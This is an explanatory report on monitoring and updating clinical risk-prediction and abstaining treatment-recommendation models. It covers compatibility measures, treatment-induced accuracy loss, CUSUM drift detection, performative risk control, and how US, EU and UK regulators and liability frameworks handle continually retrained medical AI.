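Doctors learn where a model tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, all in patients taking a certain heart drug. Doctors know this and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 affect care. The new version makes 60 errors, but they are scattered among patients for whom doctors have learned to trust the model. Doctors catch 10, so 50 affect care. The model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, but the error rate of doctors and model together has risen from 2% to 5%. Doctors may also keep overriding the new version's advice for patients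 on the heart drug, where it is now right.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, discuss two measures of how much correct behaviour an update keeps. The older one is

backwards trust compatibility = patients both versions classify correctly / patients the old version classifies correctly.

In their example with 11 patients, the old version is right about nine and the new one about ten, but the new one is wrong about one patient whom the old one classified correctly. The compatibility is therefore 8/9. This measure depends on the risk threshold, so they propose another that uses pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without:

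rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee high compatibility. If AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the lowest possible rank-based compatibility is (0.80 + 0.82 − 1)/0.80 = 0.775, so the update could reverse up to 22.5% of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues added a penalty for such reversals when training models to predict deaths in intensive care. This raised compatibility by 0.019 compared with ordinary model selection, without significantly reducing AUC. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show whether higher compatibility prevents mistakes. The compatibility measure also ignores errors that the new version fixes, even though doctors may keep correcting for them. A hospital should therefore tell its doctors which kinds of patients will get different advice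 after an update.

In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. It was rare for at least one in five predictions to change, but this was more common in older patients (4.2%) than in younger ones (1.3%). Bilionis and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not always reveal such differences.

### Falling accuracy after successful treatment

When a model's warnings help prevent complications, its measured sensitivity, share of correct alerts and AUC can all fall. Suppose a model flags 250 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would have complications. Extra care halves the flagged patients' risk, which prevents 50 complications.

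| | Without extra care | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among flagged patients | 100 | 50 |
| Complications among others | 75 | 75 |
| Flags followed by a complication | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 40% |

Successful treatment can change a model's measured performance even when the model itself hasn't changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) gives this as one reason that no validation lasts. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 40% in measured sensitivity and about 65% in the share of alerts that were correct.

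### Why watching only untreated patients misleads

Patients who received no extra care still show what happens without it, so it seems natural to judge the model on them alone. But a good model changes who those patients are. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients with a 40% risk and leaves 1,000 with a 10% risk unflagged. Doctors treat 95% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others. Counting a flag without a complication, or a complication without a flag, as an error gives these error rates:

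| Situation | Everyone, if nobody had treatment | Untreated patients only |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35% | 12.5% |
| Flagged patients' true risk falls to 20% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Doctors treat only half of flagged patients | 35% | 27% |

In the second row, the model has become much worse, but the error rate among untreated patients hardly changes because so few of them had a flag. In the third row, the model hasn't changed, but the error rate more than doubles because doctors have started to trust the model less.

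Weighting untreated patients by the inverse of their probability of going untreated could correct this in principle. But with 95% of flagged patients on treatment, each untreated patient would have to represent 20 flagged patients, and the hospital would have to know how doctors' trust was changing.

### The cumulative-sum method

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, avoid the weights by comparing untreated patients only with others who had the same predicted risk. In the table above, 40% of untreated flagged patients have complications, regardless of how many flagged patients doctors treat. If the figure falls to 20%, something other than the number of patients treated has changed.

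Their method is a form of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which factories have long used to detect faults. In its simplest form, the statistic after *t* untreated patients is

*C*(*t*) = max over *s* ≤ *t* of |Σ (*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*)|, summing from patient *s* to patient *t*.

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if patient *i* had a complication and 0 if not, and *pᵢ* is the complication rate expected at that patient's predicted risk, based on earlier patients. Chance differences tend to cancel out in the sum, whereas a lasting change keeps adding to it. Because the start of a change is unknown, the method computes the sum from every starting point *s* and keeps the largest. An alarm sounds when *C*(*t*) exceeds a limit, which the researchers set by simulating outcomes with no change.

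If the expected risk is 40% and the true risk has fallen to 20%, the sum falls by an average of 0.2 per untreated patient. After 50 such patients it is about −10, nearly three times the standard deviation of 3.5 expected from chance alone. But if doctors treat 95% of flagged patients, it takes about 1,000 flagged patients to get 50 who go untreated.

The method is valid under either of two assumptions:

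- Among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how those patients would do without treatment. If doctors also consider recorded factors such as age, the method can compare patients who match on those too.
- Doctors may choose on unrecorded grounds, but the resulting bias at each level of predicted risk stays constant over time.

Under the second assumption, doctors could always leave the fittest flagged patients untreated. The complication rate among these untreated patients might then be 30% instead of 40%, but a fall from 30% to 20% would still reveal a change. In a retraining loop, however, an update could alter how doctors choose whom to treat. If they began to leave only very fit patients untreated, the alarm could sound even though the model was as accurate as before.

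In simulations, more trust in the model usually meant slower detection. When trust was highest, a rival method detected nothing, even though it used the true propensity weights. Feng and colleagues also monitored models that engineers kept retraining while conditions stayed stable. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 10% when the method measured changes in risk directly, and below 20% when it measured them on another scale.

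They then applied the method to 2,434 surgical records, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. With a locked model and monitoring from December 2019, the alarm sounded in late 2020, after the pandemic had begun and anti-nausea treatment had changed. With a continually retrained model, no alarm sounded and AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. This is weak evidence for retraining, because monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, after much of the disruption. The test was also a simulation on past records, so the model had not influenced anyone's care.

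An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. If the laboratory has changed its units, for example, staff should correct the data feed, because retraining would build the fault into the next version.

### Correcting accuracy for treatment

The cumulative sum detects a change but doesn't measure the model's current accuracy, as Ansari and colleagues point out. They estimate what accuracy would have been without the model's influence, starting with the model's effect on the overall complication rate:

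CE(model) = CE(treatment after) × P(treated after) − CE(treatment before) × P(treated before).

CE stands for causal effect, and "before" and "after" refer to the model's introduction. The corrected share of correct alerts is then

P(complication | alert) − CE(model)/P(alert).

In the example with 250 flagged patients, suppose nobody received extra care before the model was introduced, and all the flagged patients did afterwards. The care lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so CE(model) is −0.20 × 0.25 = −0.05. The corrected figure is 0.20 + 0.05/0.25 = 40%, the true value. A similar formula restores sensitivity to 57%.

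The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. If the hospital believed that extra care lowered risk by 10 points, it would calculate 30% instead of 40%. But the hospital doesn't know the treatment effect for drug B in kidney failure. The method also assumes that there is no hidden confounding, that the outcome is yes or no, that each patient gets one prediction and that the model affects care only through its alerts. In simulations where these conditions held, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

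Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that average accuracy is an easy measure to interpret but can hide problems in small groups. Checking for overconfident predictions in every group is more sensitive, but an alarm may concern very few patients or a fault that was there from the start. Data from patients randomised to treatment or to a hold-out group would remove much of the guesswork from any of these methods.

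### Loosening the abstention threshold in steps

Monitoring finds problems after release. Performative risk control tries to prevent them by making a system less cautious in small steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so strict that it carries no risk, for example by abstaining for everyone. They then collect data and lower the threshold *λ* only as far as

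measured error at the new threshold + margin for sampling error + *τ* × (*λ*_current − *λ*_new) ≤ *α*.

The limit on the error rate is *α*. The third term allows for people changing their behaviour when the threshold changes, and *τ* is the assumed strength of that response.

Suppose *α* is 5%, the sampling margin is 1 point and *τ* is 0.2. A hospital starts at a threshold of 1, where the system always abstains. At 0.90 the measured error is 2%. Adding the sampling margin and *τ* times the change in threshold gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%, so the step is allowed. At 0.85 the total is 2.5 + 1 + 3 = 6.5%, which exceeds *α*. The hospital therefore moves to 0.90 and collects new data. If these show an error of 2.8% at 0.85, the total is 2.8 + 1 + 1 = 4.8%, and the hospital can move to 0.85.

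The true error stays within the limit at every step with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but only if *τ* is at least as large as the real response, which is usually unknown. A hospital could easily set *τ* too low if doctors suddenly stopped checking recommendations once the system covered most patients.

Li and colleagues tested the method only on credit applications, with simulated changes in applicants' behaviour. The system either approved an application automatically or passed it to a person. The method kept errors within the limit when *τ* was large enough, and sometimes even when *τ* was too small. Nobody appears to have tried the method on clinical data. Choosing between drugs would be harder, because a hospital can't count wrong recommendations the way a lender counts missed payments.

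### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before choosing a monitoring method, a hospital might want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes an intervention test for this: give patients a prediction of "high risk" or "low risk" at random, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Random assignment is necessary because a real model gives the two predictions to different kinds of patients. If *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the paper estimates the number of patients needed in each group as

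*N* = 3.84 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] / [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²].

With rates of 20% and 10%, the expected difference just reaches significance at 98 patients per group. With rates of 11% and 10%, this takes about 7,200 per group, so a small hospital might never detect such an effect. These sample sizes give only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance would take roughly twice as many patients.

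The July 2026 paper tests the method on several existing datasets, including two medical ones on breast cancer and diabetes, but it simulates the effects of the predictions. The only real responses came from an online fashion shop, where an item's position on the page stood in for the prediction. In the data on men's clothing, the effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time.

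A hospital can test whether a model's risk predictions affect patients by showing the real predictions to some patients' doctors and withholding them from others, as in a hold-out group. This deceives no one, whereas giving doctors random predictions would be dangerous in most hospitals. Finding no difference between the groups doesn't prove the predictions are safe, because they could help some patients and harm as many others.

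### What an abstaining system must log

All these checks depend on records that ordinary patient files may not contain. For each case, the system should log at least the following:

| Item | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, as the clinician saw it | To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the drug |
| Abstention and its reason | To tell a lack of evidence from a missing test or a software fault |
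| Action taken, including extra checks | To find out whether care changed in response |
| Outcome and its date, even after an abstention | To learn how patients without a recommendation fare |
| Model version and thresholds | To trace a problem to an update and identify records it may have contaminated |

Recording the model's version number is especially important when an outside company runs the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an older model, answered about a quarter of radiology exam questions differently when researchers repeated them several months later. Without a version number, a hospital could mistake such a change for a change in its patients.

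Outcomes also arrive late. If the hypothetical hospital counts complications over 30 days, it will have treated about 750 more patients before it has complete results for the first ones. In the meantime, it can monitor the model's inputs, recommendations and abstention rate.

### Reading the abstention rate

At the invented hospital, the system abstains for kidney patients, who make up 2.2% of all patients. Suppose an update cuts the abstention rate to 1.1%. One possible reason is that a randomised trial has shown B to be better for the half of these patients with milder disease. Another is that AI-written notes leave out the diagnosis for half of the kidney patients, as in the earlier example. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish these two causes, because it falls by the same amount in both cases.

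The system's abstentions can also lead to false confidence. Suppose doctors treat them as a warning and give B only to the fittest 5% of kidney patients. After ten years, five of the 100 patients given B have had complications, compared with 380 of the 1,900 given A. B's apparent advantage is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 20. A system that abstains only when the interval includes zero would now recommend B to all kidney patients, even if the whole difference came from the fitness of those who were given B.

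To tell these cases apart, engineers can run both versions on the same recent patients and list those for whom the old version abstained but the new one makes a recommendation.

| Check | More knowledge | False confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a recommendation now | A group with new, relevant data | Patients with missing details or no comparable past cases |
| Where the new evidence comes from | Randomised patients, or a fair comparison | Records shaped by earlier advice or abstentions |
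| Test cases that call for abstention | The system still abstains | The system recommends a drug |
| Later outcomes | Close to the predictions | Often worse than predicted |

No single row is conclusive. For example, outcomes can match the predictions while doctors give B only to patients who are fit, and worsen only once doctors follow the new advice for everyone.

Some abstention rules make the abstention rate uninformative. Bilionis and colleagues set their threshold so that the system would abstain in a fixed share of cases, such as 5%. If engineers reset such a threshold at every update, the rate will stay near 5% whether the system has learned a lot or has started abstaining for the wrong patients.

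## Regulation of medical systems that keep learning

Regulators have traditionally approved one version of a medical device, and a maker that changes it significantly has to apply again. This works for a locked model but not for one that engineers retrain every few months. The US, the EU and the UK have all looked for ways to approve future changes together with the device. None of them appears to have a rule for a system that recommends treatments, learns from the results and abstains when the evidence is insufficient.

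### Change control plans

In the US, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Later changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

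In its final guidance on plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA expects these plans to have three parts. The last column shows what the invented hospital's system might include.

| Part | What the maker specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it happens, and whether software or staff make it | Retrain every six months on new records |
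| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and release procedure | The new version must still abstain for a 15-year-old |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and how the maker will limit the risks | Advice to use B may leave too few patients on A |

The planned changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on more data to improve accuracy can qualify. Extending a device to a subgroup once the maker has more data about that subgroup can also qualify, which matters for a system that abstains. For example, the maker could plan for the system to start making recommendations for kidney patients once a randomised trial of 392 of them shows a clear difference between the drugs. The maker would then be setting the condition for ending the abstention before anyone saw the results. Recommending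 drug B for a different disease would need a new application.

Section 515C also gives some protection against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to match the last. A company that wants to show its device is equivalent to another device that has a change control plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a later update. When a maker updates its own device, though, protection depends on the comparisons the maker wrote into its plan.

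A recent example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. Yesil Science's blog post *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared it with a plan for future model updates. The post calls these updates automatic, but this probably means that the company can release them without a new application, not that the software retrains itself in each hospital. Its errors are also easier to detect than those of a system that chooses between drugs, because a doctor can see on the scan if an outline is wrong but can't tell from one patient's outcome whether the other drug would have worked better.

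The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a US think tank, says that even with these plans, makers have limited ability to update models or expand their uses without new submissions.

### Whether continuous retraining could qualify

The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so it doesn't rule out continuous retraining, but each new version has to pass the plan's tests before release. A system that retrained every night might qualify if it ran the authorised tests by itself before each release, but would not if new versions went straight into use.

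Such tests would be hard to design for a treatment system. The invented hospital treats about 25 patients a day, fewer than three of whom will have a complication, and it waits 30 days to learn their outcomes. One night's new records are too few to show whether a version is better than the last, so the system would have to reuse older test data. If every nightly version were slightly harmful and had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would probably pass within two weeks. Retraining twice a year would give harmful versions far fewer chances to pass and leave time to collect new test data.

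### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices, such as a chatbot that recommends a drug, that are built on models that generate text, images or other content. The paper might not cover the invented hospital's statistical model. The FDA says the paper is for discussion only and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

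The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The fullest account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that sells services to device makers. It gives these examples:

| | Less serious error | More serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | How to adjust daily insulin |
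| Acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The scale for independence has four levels: information that doesn't direct an action, advice that directs one, action under a clinician's supervision, and action without supervision. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice doesn't move it to a lower level. Recommending drug B for a patient with kidney failure would be on the second level and could have severe consequences.

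Higher-risk devices would need more evidence, but Covington points out that the paper doesn't say how much. It also doesn't explain how its grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

The paper proposes testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested. Makers would first run benchmarks for skills such as recognising emergencies and calculating doses, then confirm the results in more realistic settings, from past records up to prospective studies. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's reason, which is that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for ordinary testing.

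The most important idea for learning systems is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for drift. Each of these checks has limits in a closed loop. A fixed benchmark can show that a model has forgotten something, but not that a treatment has become less effective. When monitoring relies on recorded outcomes, successful treatment can look like falling accuracy. The FDA is already trying a similar trade in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts some digital health devices from premarket authorisation while companies collect real-world data, as MedTech Dive reports.

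### Disagreements among commenters

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over what a device's position on the grid should decide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to judge risk and plan evidence, but opposes letting them determine a device's legal class or approval route. The Chamber warns that a small difference in how a maker describes a device could greatly change the maker's obligations, so makers might design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

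The Chamber also objects to treating devices for patients as riskier by default. The FDA is concerned that patients may not recognise an error, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools, but this is only partly true in a retraining loop. The company can test the model, but the hospital has the records that show which drug each patient received and whether the doctor followed the model's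 advice.

Views on monitoring also differ. Innolitics favours gathering much of the evidence after release, because a premarket study tests only one version. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar shift but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. MedTech Dive reports that the device industry group AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, opposed prescriptive new monitoring requirements and said existing quality rules were robust. The American Hospital Association disagreed, saying that existing frameworks don't fully account for problems such as model drift, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

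Suppose the invented hospital's system gives B to all 200 kidney patients a year, and B's true complication rate is 29%, compared with a known 20% on A. Monitoring would need about 168 patients, or ten months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, plus a month's wait for the last outcomes. By then B would have caused about 17 extra complications. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for premarket evidence when errors are mild or quickly visible, but not in this case.

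### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include medical software that needs an independent assessment before sale. Makers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures to address any such feedback loops.

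The wording may be too narrow to cover problems caused by retraining. In the earlier preventive care example, the first model's estimate was correct, but doctors' response to it led the second model to underestimate the untreated risk. The feedback loop caused an error even though the first output was not biased. A regulator could read the provision more broadly, but the Act doesn't prescribe a remedy such as a hold-out group. A maker might instead delete the records of flagged patients who had no complication, which can make the estimates worse.

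The Act has its own version of a change control plan. Under Article 43, a change to a learning system doesn't require a new assessment if the maker specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documents.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to makers of medical devices. Under the Act as passed, it applies to them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028. A separate proposal in December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly.

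In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change control plans. In 2023 it published non-binding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, under which planned changes should be limited in scope and backed by evidence. In October 2026, UK and US officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

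### Models built inside academic medical centres

Most of these rules are designed for a company that sells a finished device, but a learning health system may build its own model. US law also excludes some software from device regulation, including certain tools that let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation themselves. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says confusion over which tools count as devices has made hospitals hesitant to adopt them. Ethics boards have used FDA standards to judge research risk, so researchers may face more scrutiny than a medical records company deploying an equivalent model.

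Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. University of California Health, which has six academic health centres, made a related request, for regulatory sandboxes, in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

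One advantage of the proposal for a retraining loop is that a hospital that builds its own model also controls the records, the hold-out group and the fallback. But the hospital would have an interest in judging its model favourably, so someone outside the hospital should check the results. Separate local models could also slow learning about rare types of patient, so a good framework would require hospitals to share evidence.

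Others prefer central control. In an article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. The office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard, and developers' fees would fund it.

EU medical device law sets lighter requirements for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. One condition is that no equivalent product on the market meets the needs of the institution's patients.

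### Clearance and patient outcomes

FDA clearance is little evidence that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
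| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because a search like this misses trials in other registries and papers that don't name the device. Even ten times as many would be only about 2% of devices. Some devices, such as those that only sharpen an image, may not need a trial of patient outcomes. One reason the numbers are so low is that the usual US route to market, the 510(k), relies on similarity to an existing device and often requires no clinical trial, as the Bipartisan Policy Center notes.

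Failing to measure a device's effect on patients is especially serious if the device later changes, because the maker can then show that an update is as accurate as the original version, but not that it is as beneficial.

### Whether a device has to abstain

No current US, EU or UK rule appears to require a device to abstain when evidence about a treatment is weak, or to report how often it abstains. The closest thing to such a rule is a benchmark in the FDA's discussion paper that covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another benchmark would penalise refusing too often, so a maker couldn't pass by always abstaining. An FDA advisory committee has also recommended that premarket evaluation include uncertainty estimates and error rates.

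Requirements for a fallback are stronger, but they mostly concern technical failures. The FDA's rules for insulin pumps that connect to separate controllers require safe treatment to continue when the connection fails, and the maker has to test this. The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to use backup or fail-safe plans, and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it safely where appropriate. These rules don't specify what care a patient should receive when the software works correctly but has data from only ten similar patients.

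Regulators could close much of this gap through change control plans. A plan could list the groups for whom the system abstains, the fallback for each and the evidence that would end the abstention. Manufacturers would also need to report abstention rates by group, since the overall rate can be low even when one group never gets a recommendation.

### Who is responsible for a deferred case

The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a framework, which does not have the force of law, for assigning liability when clinical AI harms patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and that it also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can shift legal costs from one party to another. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors,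 health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA argues that protecting patients requires each party to answer for its own part.

That principle suggests a reasonable division of responsibility when the system defers a case. The doctor who takes over is responsible for the treatment decision, the developer for whether the system abstained when it should have and whether its message was clear, and the hospital for having someone available to take the case.

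Making the doctor responsible for everything after a deferral would be unfair and could also distort the abstention threshold. A developer liable for bad recommendations but not for delays would have reason to ignore the harm of waiting. In the earlier example where kidney patients go untreated for hours while they wait for a specialist, the developer's system would then abstain even though recommending B would be better for the patients.

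Doctors are also an imperfect safeguard. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that regulators should plan for clinicians' limitations and test AI with minimal clinical oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Developers and hospitals can anticipate one such limitation, because Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more needed treatments after an abstention. Before a system goes live, the hospital should specify who takes each kind of deferred case and how quickly they must respond. The system should keep the case open until that person accepts it, so that no patient waits while the software and the doctor each appear to have handed the case to the other.
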